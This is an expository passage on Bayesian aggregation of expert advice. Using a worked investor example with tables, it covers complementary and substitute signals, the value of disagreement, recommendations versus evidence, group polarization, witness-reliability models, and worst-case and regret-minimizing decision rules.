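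Some natural examples of complements stop being complements after a small change. Knowing how competent a weather forecaster is seems worthless without his forecast and useful with it. If the news about his competence also bears very slightly on tomorrow's weather, however, it has some value alone for someone almost exactly undecided about taking an umbrella, and it may have none after a forecast too strong for it to overturn. Börgers and colleagues conclude that such a change stops the signals in the forecaster example from being complements, but not those in the code example. They also find that when there are more states or more possible reports, meaning reversal is still necessary in many cases but no longer sufficient.

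### Substitution near the threshold

Most pairs are neither substitutes nor complements in every decision, so each decision has to be checked separately. With the investor's payoffs, the independent pair is worth less than the sum of the two experts' separate values only when her prior is between about 0.49 and 0.72, a range that contains the threshold of 0.6. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general version of this in *All Substitution Is Local*. One expert can lower another's value only if at least one of his own reports would take the decision maker across a threshold. Otherwise, he leaves the other's value unchanged or raises it.

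Suppose A's report alone could not change the investor's choice, so it is worth 0 to her. By the theorem that free information can't hurt, adding it to B's report can't reduce her expected payoff. A's report is therefore worth at least 0 when she has B's, which is at least as much as it is worth alone. Shah and colleagues present their theorem as true for sources related in any way, but they note that their measure of interaction describes what really happens only under conditional independence. The argument from free information doesn't require conditional independence.

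Two experts' reports can be substitutes only if one report alone can move the investor's belief across the threshold for investing, but that doesn't guarantee that they are. At a prior of 0.45, a "for" from either A or B would make her invest. A's report alone is worth 3 and B's alone is worth 2.25, but the two together are worth 11.7. This is because she takes on too many bad projects when she follows one endorsement, and requiring a second removes most of them.

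With more than two actions, it also matters which threshold each expert's report can move her belief across. Shah and colleagues set up a choice among three actions, one suited to each of three states. The first source helps to identify the first state, and the second source helps to identify the second. When the third state is by far the most likely, the first source is worthless alone, but consulting it raises the second source's value from 0.068 to 0.085. If the first source indicates that the first state is unlikely, the remaining doubt is mostly between the second and third states, which the second source can help resolve. When the first two states are equally likely and the third is improbable, both sources help with the same choice, so the second source is worth 2.5 alone but only 0.09 after the first.

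The payoffs can matter as much as the prior. Chen and Waggoner consider someone who announces a probability and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. For her, conditionally independent experts are substitutes at every prior. Write $H(B)$ for the entropy of B's report, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With this payoff, the value of B's report is its entropy before she knows the state minus its entropy once she does:

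$$\text{before A reports: } H(B)-H(B\mid\text{state}),\qquad\text{after A reports: } H(B\mid A)-H(B\mid\text{state})$$

The subtracted term is the same in both, because conditional independence means that A's report doesn't help to predict B's once she knows the state. Before she knows it, A's report does help, so $H(B\mid A)$ is no greater than $H(B)$. At a prior of 0.4, with logarithms to base 2, A is worth 0.118 alone, B is worth 0.064, and the two together are worth 0.173, slightly less than the sum. At the same prior, neither report alone is worth anything to the investor, but the two together are.

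This result is specific to the logarithm. Chen and Waggoner show that it can fail for the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score. In their example, the prior is 0.9 and each of two experts is right 80% of the time. By that score, one expert is worth 0.030 and both are worth 0.068. The pair is worth more than twice as much as one expert because it takes two reports against such a strong prior to change it much.

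### Is disagreement between experts a good sign?

Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, study whether an investor choosing two advisers should look for a pair who usually agree. They hold each expert's reporting distribution fixed and change only the joint distribution, as with A and B above. They assume two states and two truthful experts, each with two possible reports.

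Only two numbers remain to be chosen for A and B. The probability that both endorse a good project can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the probability that both endorse a bad one can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The table shows the four combinations of the extreme values and the independent case.

| Both endorse, if good | Both endorse, if bad | How often they disagree (prior 0.4) | Value at prior 0.4 | Value at prior 0.7 |
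|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 14% | 0 | 13 |
| 0.48 (independent) | 0.12 (independent) | 45% | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% | 15 | 27 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 66% | 16 | 13.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% | 24 | 17.5 |

No other joint distribution can beat the best of the four extremes in a given decision. Every other distribution is a mixture of these four, and Cheng and Börgers point out that the investor would do at least as well if she were told which of the four her project came from. The largest possible value at a prior of 0.4 is therefore 24.

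Cheng and Börgers prove that there is always exactly one worst joint distribution, and every other one is more informative than it in Blackwell's sense. If one expert alone is better than the other for every decision, as A is better than B, then in the worst case the weaker expert's report is a garbling of the stronger one's. If neither is better for every decision, the worst case is the kind of pair that A and E form in the table above.

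They also prove that conditional independence is never the best case. The investor would always gain if the distribution moved from independence directly away from the worst one. For A and B, that change leads to the fourth row of the table, where the experts disagree about two projects in three instead of fewer than half, but are certain to be right when they agree.

The third row differs because the experts' disagreement is itself informative. If A says "for" and B says "against", the probability that the project is good is 0.727, and if A says "against" and B says "for", it is 1. If both endorse it, the probability is only 0.471. The investor should invest exactly when her advisers disagree. Neither this pair nor the one in the last row is better for all decisions. The last row's pair is better at a prior of 0.4, and the third row's is much better at 0.7, where her main need is a reliable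 warning. Two rejections provide that warning, since good projects never receive them and 60% of bad ones do.

How often two experts disagree is only a rough guide to their value. The pair that disagrees most in the table is not the most valuable at either prior, and rare disagreement can be very informative. Cheng and Börgers consider a symmetric expert who is right 80% of the time and another who is right 60% of the time. If the second is a garbling of the first, they disagree in a third of cases and the second adds nothing. If the second disagrees only when the first is right, they disagree in a fifth of cases, but every disagreement reveals the state.

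Cheng and Börgers acknowledge that some joint distributions may not be available to someone forming a real committee. An investor can look for an adviser trained in a different field from A, but she can't ensure that the two advisers' mistakes never coincide. They also note that the case for diversity may reverse if experts have reasons to lie, because two experts with the same information can be used to check each other.

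### Choosing one expert when there are other sources

Blackwell's ranking, which places A above B for every decision, assumes that the investor will hear only one of them. If she has another source, B's report can be more valuable to her than A's. Suppose B relays A's "for" as before, and an auditor who knows the truth will tell her only whether B's report is correct. At a prior of 0.4, the auditor's answer is worth nothing alone. Combined with B's report, it reveals the state, so the two are worth 40. A's report and the auditor's answer are together worth only 23, because after A's "for" she doesn't know what B reported.

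Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, determine when one expert is more valuable than another regardless of the decision and what other sources are available. The better expert must satisfy a condition they call *reveal-or-refine*: each of that expert's reports either reveals the state or *refines* the other expert's report, meaning that anyone who hears it knows what the other expert said. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Signals*, find that a version of this condition also determines whether one expert is more valuable when information arrives over time and the decision maker acts in stages.

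A fails the test even when B is only passing on A's opinion. When A says "against", his report refines B's, since B then always says "against" too. But when A says "for", B repeats it only three times in four, so A's report doesn't refine B's, and it doesn't reveal the state either. A would pass if he also told the investor what B was going to say.

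## What is lost when experts say only what they would do?

So far A and B have given their reports with fixed probabilities, and how they decide what to recommend has not mattered. Suppose instead that each expert privately reaches a favorable or unfavorable finding and then recommends what he would do. A's finding is favorable for 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, and B's is favorable for 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the same figures we used earlier for their reports. Both experts share the investor's prior of 0.4 and her payoffs, so each recommends investing only if his own finding raises his probability that the project is good above 0.6.

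De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) point out in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that an expert's recommendation is a garbling of his finding. He turns the finding into a probability and the probability into an action, and two different findings can become indistinguishable at either step.

If she hears only one expert, she loses nothing by hearing his recommendation instead of his finding. She has the same prior and payoffs as he does, so he recommends the action she would choose if she knew the finding. Several findings might lead him to say "for", but she would invest after any of them, so knowing which one he made wouldn't change her choice. This holds for any number of states and actions, but only for the decision he had in mind. If the loss on a bad project fell to 100 after A had spoken, the threshold would be 0.5, and she couldn't tell whether his "against" came from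 a probability of 0.182 or 0.571.

### Two experts who always recommend against

A favorable finding raises either expert's probability from 0.4 to 0.571, which is still below the 0.6 needed to invest. Both experts therefore recommend against investing whatever they find, so their recommendations have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the investor stays out. In 26% of cases, however, both findings are favorable. The probability given both is 0.727, so she should have invested. Knowing both findings would be worth 8.4 to her, while the recommendations are worth 0.

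How much she loses depends on her prior, which the experts are assumed to share.

| Prior | Value of both findings | Value of both recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2.65 | 0 |

When the prior is between about 0.43 and 0.72, each expert would invest only after a favorable finding, so his recommendation reveals what he found and no information is lost. At 0.8, A's recommendation still reveals his finding, but B would invest even after an unfavorable one. At 0.85, both would invest regardless, so the investor never learns when both findings were unfavorable.

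At a prior of 0.4, she could recover the full 8.4 from a one-word answer by each expert if she asked whether his finding was favorable instead of what he would do.

The 8.4 also depends on the findings being conditionally independent, as she assumes. De Oliveira and colleagues study a decision maker who cares only about the payoff she can guarantee under the worst possible joint distribution of the findings. With two states, she can guarantee as much from recommendations as from the evidence behind them, and she can always follow unanimous advice. With more states, she may be able to guarantee less from the recommendations. In one of their examples, two experts recommend the same action whatever they observe, although their observations together identify the state. She can guarantee 2 from the observations but only 1.1 from the recommendations.

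### When the pooled evidence overrules everyone

The investor at 0.4 who saw both favorable findings would be right to reject a unanimous recommendation. Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, studies how far a group's decision can differ from its members' recommendations. In his model, everyone has the same payoffs. Each member recommends the best action given his own finding, and the group then pools the findings and takes the best action given all of them. An *action profile* lists the members' recommendations and the group's decision. A collection of profiles is *rational* if a single joint distribution of states and findings gives every profile in the collection a positive probability.

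With no restrictions on that distribution, essentially all profiles are rational. An earlier version, *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006), states the conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, every state must have a positive prior probability, and every action in the profile must be best for some belief that rules out no state. A single joint distribution then makes all such profiles possible, including those where everyone recommends one action and the group takes another.

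A and B can produce such a case if the prior is raised to 0.45 and both findings are favorable for 40% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, as in one of the joint distributions of the previous section. Either favorable finding alone gives a probability of 0.621, so both experts recommend investing. Together the two findings give 0.522, so she should not invest. Each expert is encouraged by a finding that is good news mainly when he is the only one to make it. Sobel's general proof uses the same reasoning, since a member who receives a certain signal can't tell whether everyone received it or only he did, and the two possibilities can have opposite implications.

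Conditional independence rules this out for beliefs, because the members' posteriors then determine the group's posterior by the rule for announced probabilities given earlier. For two states and two actions, conditional independence also limits what the group can do. Let $T$ be the threshold odds, $\pi$ the shared prior odds, and $o_A$ and $o_B$ the two experts' posterior odds. By that rule, the pooled odds are $o_A\,o_B/\pi$.

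If both experts recommend investing, $o_A$ and $o_B$ are both above $T$. If the investor would have stayed out without advice, $\pi$ is no greater than $T$, so the pooled odds are also above $T$ and she should invest. She is therefore always right to follow a unanimous recommendation to change her decision, but a unanimous recommendation to keep it may be wrong, because each expert may have found evidence for a change that was too weak by itself to change his recommendation.

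Sobel describes a similar case, with a threshold of one half, and concludes that the group must agree with its unanimous members. This conclusion needs a condition on the prior that he doesn't state. Suppose a state has a prior probability of 0.9, and two members each see an independent finding that alone lowers it to 0.6. Both members still act as if the state were true, but the two findings together lower its probability to 0.2.

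With more actions available, the experts' combined findings can justify going further in the direction they recommend than any of them would go alone. Suppose the investor can again choose a pilot, which gains or loses 40 and is her best option when the probability is between 0.5 and about 0.65. At a prior of 0.4, an expert with a favorable finding now recommends the pilot. If both recommend it, the probability is 0.727 and she should make the full investment, which brings her 8.4 on average, compared with 4.8 if she follows their advice and runs the pilot. Adding the pilot also makes the recommendations more informative, because without it an expert would advise against investing even after a favorable finding.

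Groups tend to choose more extreme options than their average member would. Psychologists call this *group polarization* and have often treated it as a mistake. Sobel shows that it need not be a mistake, even under strong assumptions. In his model, the action can be any number from 0 to 1, and the states and findings are ordered. Given the state, members draw their findings independently from the same distribution, and higher findings are relatively more likely in higher states. As the state rises, the gain from moving to a higher action either rises too or changes sign once, from negative to positive. Estimating the number of balls in an urn and dividing savings between a safe asset and a risky one both fit these assumptions.

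Under these assumptions, almost any group choice is rational given a single set of recommendations, so someone who knows only the recommendations and the type of problem can't conclude that the group chose badly. If a higher finding always means a strictly higher recommendation, there is one exception, which occurs when all members but one recommend the same extreme. When everyone else recommends the minimum, the remaining member learns that they all had the lowest possible finding. Because that is bad news, the group can't rationally go above his recommendation. Choices on two occasions can also be irrational together even if each is rational alone. If every member recommends at least as much on the second occasion as on the first, and the problem is otherwise unchanged, a rational group must choose at least as much on the second occasion.

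The group's decision is sure to lie between its members' lowest and highest recommendations only if the problem is what Sobel calls *invariant*, meaning that whenever all members make the same finding, the group does what each of them would have done alone. He considers this a strong requirement. A second independent finding that matches an encouraging first one usually encourages people further, as it does the investor. In the savings problem, a large enough group will nearly always put almost everything or almost nothing into the risky asset, unless the two assets pay the same. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) gives conditions under which a group's best actions vary more than its members' do.

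None of this proves that real groups polarize for good reasons. Sobel cites research by Barber and Odean showing that investment clubs hold riskier investments than individuals do, as his model would predict. But the clubs also earned lower returns, which is hard to reconcile with a model where groups share information honestly and use it perfectly.

### Cautious and bold experts

An expert need not have the investor's threshold. To see what difference this makes, suppose an analyst grades each project from 1 to 5.

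| Grade | If the project is good | If it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Posterior at a prior of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1/7 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1/3 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.824 |

The analyst keeps the grade to himself and says only "for" or "against". If his threshold is 0.6, he says "for" to projects graded 4 or 5. These include 65% of good projects and 15% of bad ones, so a "for" has a likelihood ratio of 4.33. A bold analyst with a threshold of 0.3 also says "for" to grade 3, and a cautious one with a threshold of 0.75 says it only to grade 5. The last two columns give the value to the investor of one such analyst, and of two if their grades are conditionally independent.

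| Analyst's threshold | Likelihood ratio of "for" | Posterior after "for" | Posterior after "against" | Value of one | Value of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 0.618 | 0.133 | 2.5 | 17.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.33 | 0.743 | 0.215 | 12.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 0.824 | 0.313 | 9.5 | 14.3 |

All three analysts have the same evidence. "For" is stronger evidence from the cautious one, because he doesn't say it when the grade is weaker, and "against" is stronger evidence from the bold one. In general, an expert says "for" when the likelihood ratio of his evidence exceeds his threshold odds divided by his prior odds. Optimism therefore has the same effect as boldness. An analyst with a threshold of 0.6 and a prior of 0.7 endorses the same projects as one with a threshold of 0.3 and a prior of 0.4.

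A single analyst's advice is worth most to the investor when his threshold matches hers. It is then worth 12.5, necessarily the same as seeing his grades. Suen (2004) argues in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* that someone predisposed to one action gets little use from an adviser who sets a low threshold for recommending the alternative. For example, if the investor's prior were 0.35, the bold analyst's "for" would raise her probability to only 0.567 and his advice would be worth nothing, while the cautious analyst's would still be worth 7.4.

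Suen adds that people who prefer like-minded advisers for this reason will tend to have their existing views confirmed, which can polarize opinion. The cautious analyst recommends against 65% of good projects, so a doubtful investor who consults him will usually become more doubtful even when the project is good. Her beliefs are still right on average over all projects, because his rare endorsements raise her confidence much more than his rejections lower it.

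With two analysts the ranking changes, and the bold pair is the most valuable. The investor can require both to say "for", so neither has to be strict on his own. If she saw both grades, she would invest whenever the two likelihood ratios multiplied to more than 2.25, and the pair would be worth 20.0. She would invest on a 5 and a 3, or a 4 and a 3, but not on a 4 and a 1. The matching pair, who both have thresholds of 0.6, report each of these combinations as one "for" and one "against". Her probability after a split is 0.543, so she turns them all down and loses 5.1. Two bold analysts both endorse the good combinations that include a 3. Their main fault is that they also both endorse projects with two 3s, which costs her 2.

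### What to ask for instead

The investor could ask each expert for his probability that the project is good. Each expert then has to put a number on his judgment, but he can ignore her payoffs, and she can use his answer for any decision about the project. To combine the two answers, however, she has to know each expert's prior, even when their findings are conditionally independent, and often she won't. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, study people who state their beliefs to each other without knowing each other's priors. If the priors are correlated, all the private information eventually comes out. If they are independent, some of it never does, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely.

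Asking for a likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because the ratio depends on neither the expert's prior nor his payoffs. But the expert has to judge how probable his evidence would be in each state, which is harder than saying how confident he is, and the listener has to trust that judgment. For the reasons given in the first section, Lund and Iyer would rather have experts supply data on how their methods have performed and discuss the models they might have used instead.

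She could also ask for the evidence itself. This asks the least of the expert but the most of her, because she has to know how probable each combination of evidence is in each state. It can be worth the effort when the findings are not conditionally independent. In the earlier example, where the project is good if two random bits differ, an expert who sees one bit would report a probability of 0.4, a likelihood ratio of 1 and a recommendation of "against" whatever the bit is, so she needs the bits themselves to learn whether the project is good.

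| What both experts report | A and B's findings | Two analysts' grades | Two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation at a threshold of 0.6 | 0 | 14.9 | 0 |
| A probability | 8.4 | 20.0 | 0 |
| A likelihood ratio | 8.4 | 20.0 | 0 |
| The evidence itself | 8.4 | 20.0 | 40 |

Probabilities and likelihood ratios lose information only when different findings lead to the same number. Sometimes a better question can distinguish those findings. In an example from Sobel, much like the two bits, the right action depends on the product of several numbers, each 1 or −1, and each group member sees one of them. A member learns nothing about the product from one number, so all members recommend the same action whatever they see. But if the group asked each member for his probabilities for the separate numbers, his answer would reveal the one he saw.

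Fuller reports also give experts more room to exaggerate when their interests differ from the listener's. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) finds that voting reduces members' evidence to a ranking, which loses information but limits this manipulation.

A less demanding remedy is to keep the recommendation and also ask each expert how likely the other is to recommend investing. At a prior of 0.8, B always says "for", but he would estimate the chance that A does too at 76% after a favorable finding and 68% after an unfavorable one. The investor could infer B's finding from this estimate and recover the 4.2 she was losing. At a prior of 0.4, the question is useless because each expert knows that the other will say "against".

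Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, test this remedy for a listener who doesn't know the joint distribution of states and findings. They measure her *regret*, here the most her chance of choosing correctly could fall below that of someone who knows the distribution and sees the findings. If the findings can be related in any way, predictions don't help, because her regret is at least 0.5 with or without them, and she can achieve 0.5 by always following the first expert. If the findings are conditionally independent and she doesn't randomize, predictions let her cut her regret from 0.5 to 1/3 by following the expert who better predicted the other's recommendation when the two disagree. But she can cut it to 0.25 without predictions by tossing a coin whenever they disagree, and no rule that uses predictions does better, even with randomizing.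 When both experts are equally good and always change their recommendation with their finding, predictions do lower a randomizing listener's regret, but only from 0.172 to about 0.167.

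## What should be done when the experts' reliability or overlap is unknown?

Suppose the investor knows how often A and B each endorse good and bad projects, but not how their reports are related. The experts may work independently, or B may repeat three in four of A's endorsements. Her prior that a project is good is 0.4. Investing whenever both say "for" earns her 8.4 on average if they work independently, but loses her 3 on average if B copies A.

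A Bayesian gives each possibility a probability. If $q$ is her probability that the experts are independent, the policy has an expected payoff of

$$8.4\,q-3\,(1-q),$$

which is positive when $q$ is above 3/11.4, or about 0.26. She can therefore invest after two endorsements even if she thinks copying is more than twice as likely as independence.

Before she hears the reports, the investor puts the probability that the experts are independent at 0.26. Agreement is evidence of copying, since both experts endorse 42% of projects if B copies A and only 26.4% if they are independent. Two endorsements therefore lower her probability of independence to 18%, which is still just enough to justify investing.

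She can learn more from the experts' past reports, even without knowing how the projects turned out. If the experts are independent, A rejects and B endorses the same project in about 16% of all cases. If B copies A, this never happens, so a single such project rules out copying. Ten past projects without one would lower her probability of independence from 50% to about 15%.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann use a murder inquiry to show two ways sources can fail to be independent. One witness says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that agreement means little if the witnesses conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

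### A witness who may be answering at random

The investor may also be unsure how reliable each expert is. Bovens and Hartmann have a simple model of this, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with a rival. A witness is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. Let $h$ be the listener's prior that the project is good, $\rho$ her probability that the witness is reliable, and $a$ the probability that a randomizer says "for". The likelihood ratio of a "for" is then

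$$\frac{P(\text{for}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{for}\mid\text{bad})}=\frac{\rho+(1-\rho)\,a}{(1-\rho)\,a},$$

and her trust in the witness after hearing it is

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{for})=\frac{h\rho}{h\rho+(1-\rho)\,a}.$$

She uses the same report to update both her belief about the project and her trust in the witness. The table shows the results for two witnesses when $h$ is 0.4 and both $\rho$ and $a$ are 0.5, assuming the witnesses' reliabilities are independent.

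| Reports | Probability that the project is good | Trust in witness 1 | Trust in witness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Witness 1 says "for" | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| Both say "for" | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 1 says "for", 2 says "against" | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.4 |

A single "for" raises her estimate of the project but lowers her trust in the witness, because a reliable witness would say "for" only 40% of the time, while a randomizer says it half the time. If the other witness agrees, her trust in both rises above its starting point. If he disagrees, her trust in both falls, because at least one of them must be a randomizer.

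Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that real sources rarely answer at random, but defend the model as a minimal description of a source the listener knows almost nothing about. For a single report, the model is equivalent to an ordinary reporting distribution. A's rates of 0.8 and 0.4 are the same as those of a witness who has a 40% chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise says "for" two times in three. The investor can therefore use her average rates for a single report and ignore her uncertainty about them.

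She can't ignore uncertainty about reliability when several reports depend on the same unknown. Suppose the two witnesses trained together, so that either both are reliable or both are randomizers. Two endorsements then raise her probability for the project to 0.769, rather than the 0.857 she would reach if their reliabilities were independent, although her trust in each witness rises further, to 0.615.

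Agreement between witnesses is the strongest evidence when unreliable witnesses would rarely agree by chance. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines what it calls "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses make an initially less plausible report more credible than a more plausible one. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses name a suspect at random. One witness's accusation makes the accused 75% likely to be guilty if there are two suspects, but only 50.5% likely if there are a hundred. If two witnesses name the same person, the probability rises to 90% with two suspects and 99% with a hundred, because two unreliable witnesses would rarely pick the same name from a list of a hundred.

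The philosopher Erik Olsson's rival model also allows for witnesses who are wrong more often than right. The listener has a probability distribution over every level of reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). When a witness reports that a claim is true, she multiplies her odds on the claim by m/(1 − m), where m is the distribution's mean, and she also updates the distribution. This lets her discover a liar, which is impossible in the basic Bovens–Hartmann model. However, Merdes and colleagues point out that her priors can then determine whether a report counts for or against a claim.

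They also note that Olsson's model treats repeated reports from one source as independent. Suppose the investor considers all levels of reliability equally likely. A first "for" leaves her probability that the project is good at 0.4 and lowers her average trust in the source to 0.467, so a second "for" from the same source lowers her probability to 0.368. The correct answer is still 0.4, because under that assumption the source is as likely to say "for" twice about a bad project as about a good one. The error comes from updating belief and trust separately, even though after the first "for" the source is more likely to be reliable if the project is good than if it is bad.

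Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the problem of building trust from testimony alone. A listener who can't check any report directly can only compare it with her own opinion and what other witnesses say. If her opinion is wrong, she will at first lose trust in the witnesses who are right.

### Preparing for the worst joint distribution

Someone who can't put a probability on copying might look for a policy that does well however the experts are related. De Oliveira and colleagues study a decision maker who wants the highest payoff she can guarantee under any joint distribution of the experts' reports. They prove that with two states and two actions, she should use only the expert whose report is most valuable on its own.

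In their example, public health officials must decide whether to give a treatment to patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. It gains 30 for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together. Treating patients who cough yields

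$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\times 30-0.5\times 20)=8.5,$$

and treating those without a fever yields 6.5, so the officials should go by the cough and disregard the fever.

If the symptoms were conditionally independent, the best policy would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which would yield 8.75. But under the worst joint distribution, that policy yields only 7.5. The officials would risk losing 1 to gain 0.25.

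The proof is short for A and B. The payoff from following A alone doesn't depend on how the reports are related, so it is guaranteed. No strategy can guarantee more, because B might be copying A, in which case the pair is worth only what A is worth. When neither expert is better for every decision, the proof uses geometry. Each way of using an expert's report gives a probability of investing if the project is good and a probability of investing if it is bad. Plotted as points, the pairs available from each expert's report form a region. Under the worst joint distribution, using both reports can achieve only the points in the two regions and mixtures of those points. The expected payoff is linear in the two probabilities, so its maximum is at a corner of this combined region, and every corner lies in one expert's region.

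At a prior of 0.4, neither A nor B is worth anything alone, so this investor stays out even after two endorsements. Investing on two endorsements yields −11 in the worst case, compared with −3 from copying. In that worst case, the experts agree as often as possible on bad projects and as seldom as possible on good ones.

The theorem also covers experts whose reliability is uncertain. The decision maker compares the value she is guaranteed by following each expert under the worst reporting distribution she considers possible for him. At a prior of 0.5, following A is worth 10 and following B is worth 7.5. But if A might endorse as many as 45% of bad projects instead of 40%, following him guarantees only 6.25, and she should follow B.

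Only some kinds of partial knowledge about the dependence help. If the investor at 0.4 knows that A and B are independent of each other but not how either is related to E, the hard-to-please expert, she can treat A and B as a single source worth 8.4, but she should still follow E, who is worth 11. De Oliveira and colleagues show that learning that the experts' reports are related only because they drew on a common source doesn't help at all, because a suitable common source can produce any joint distribution.

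### More actions and unanimous advice

With more than two actions, a decision maker may need more than one source. Suppose the officials can also give a flu treatment, which gains 30 for a flu patient and loses 20 for a Covid patient. If a patient gets both treatments, the payoffs add up. Using either symptom alone for both decisions guarantees 15. Using the cough for the Covid treatment and the fever for the flu treatment guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17.

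De Oliveira and colleagues extend this to any decision with two states. They order the actions, treat the choice as a series of steps from one action to the next, and use the best source for each step. The investor who can also run a pilot, gaining or losing 40, has one step from staying out to the pilot and another from the pilot to the full investment. At a prior of 0.6, A is the better guide to whether to do at least the pilot, guaranteeing 12.8 against E's 10.4, and E is the better guide to whether to go further, guaranteeing 13.6 against A's 11.2. Using A for the first step and E for the second guarantees 26.4, compared with 24 for either alone.

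| A says | E says | Action |
|---|---|---|
| For | For | Invest |
| For | Against | Run the pilot |
| Against | For | Toss a coin between the pilot and the full investment |
| Against | Against | Stay out |

The third row needs a coin because the two steps give conflicting answers. Always running the pilot there would reduce the guarantee to 24.

This procedure follows unanimous advice, unlike Sobel's Bayesian group, which may rightly reject advice that all its members give. Each step follows some expert's view of that step. If every expert alone would choose the pilot, each favors the step up to it and opposes the step beyond, so she runs the pilot whichever experts she consults. More generally, de Oliveira and colleagues show that she can always get the best guarantee without going beyond the most extreme recommendations she receives.

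With two states, the decision maker needs at most n − 1 experts to choose among n actions, however many experts are available. She can ignore an expert who is not the best at any step, even if that expert is good at all of them. With three or more states, she may need several experts even to choose between two actions.

De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people ignore free information when a lot is at stake, and cite a finding that only 16.1% of patients sought a second opinion about their cancer treatment. If people skipped advice because getting it took too much money or effort, they should seek more of it as the stakes rise. In their model, by contrast, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change what people do. The finding fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since patients may also trust their doctor or be too ill to look for another.

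The guarantee applies to a policy chosen before the reports arrive. The economists Levy and Razin instead consider the worst joint distribution after the reports arrive, which de Oliveira and colleagues think may suit a one-off decision better. The two approaches can conflict. At a prior of 0.5, following A guarantees 10. But under the worst joint distribution for each pair of reports, the probability that the project is good is 0.571 if A and B both say "for", and 0.333 if A says "for" and B says "against". An investor who reasons this way with no limits on the possible joint distributions never invests and earns nothing. She is too pessimistic, because the distribution that makes two endorsements weakest also makes a "for" from A and an "against" from B strong evidence that the project is good.

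### Minimizing regret

An investor who accepts a guarantee of 0 may forgo a payoff of 24. She could instead minimize her worst-case regret, which here is the payoff she loses by not knowing the joint distribution. The table compares three policies at a prior of 0.4 under five joint distributions of A's and B's reports. Under the last policy, she invests with probability 26% when both experts endorse the investment.

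| Both endorse, if good | Both endorse, if bad | Best possible | Stay out | Invest after two endorsements | Invest after 26% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 (B copies A) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.8 |
| 0.48 | 0.12 (independent) | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | −11 | −2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 6.2 |
| **Greatest regret** | | | **24** | **26** | **17.8** |

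No other policy has a maximum regret below 17.8. Randomizing hedges between the third and fifth rows, where opposite policies do best. A Bayesian with a prior over the rows would never gain by randomizing.

For many similar experts, minimizing regret and maximizing the guarantee lead to the same rule. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies how to guess the state from the reports of experts with identical reporting distributions but an unknown joint distribution. With enough experts, the only rule that minimizes regret is to follow one expert chosen at random. For experts like A, five are enough. Every good project might get exactly four endorsements from the five, and every bad one exactly two. Someone who knew this would always guess right. Since regret is measured against someone who knows the joint distribution, and that person can be perfect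 in the worst case, keeping regret low means guessing right as often as possible in that case, and following one expert does this.

Majority voting does much worse. If each expert is only slightly better than chance, just under half of them may endorse most good projects and just over half may endorse most bad ones. The majority is then almost always wrong, but each expert's own record stays above chance because all the experts are right about the few remaining projects.

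With only two experts, picking one at random can lead to more regret than necessary. Suppose two experts like A disagree and the prior is one half. By the formula in Arieli and colleagues' paper, the decision maker should guess "good" one time in three, which limits her regret to a 13-point loss in her chance of being right. Picking an expert at random means guessing "good" half the time, which has a regret of 20 points.

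### When the reporting distributions are unknown too

Pan and colleagues assume the listener knows even less: she hears two recommendations but doesn't know either expert's reporting distribution. As the previous section explained, if the experts' findings are independent and she doesn't randomize, she can lower her regret to 1/3 by asking each expert to predict the other's recommendation.

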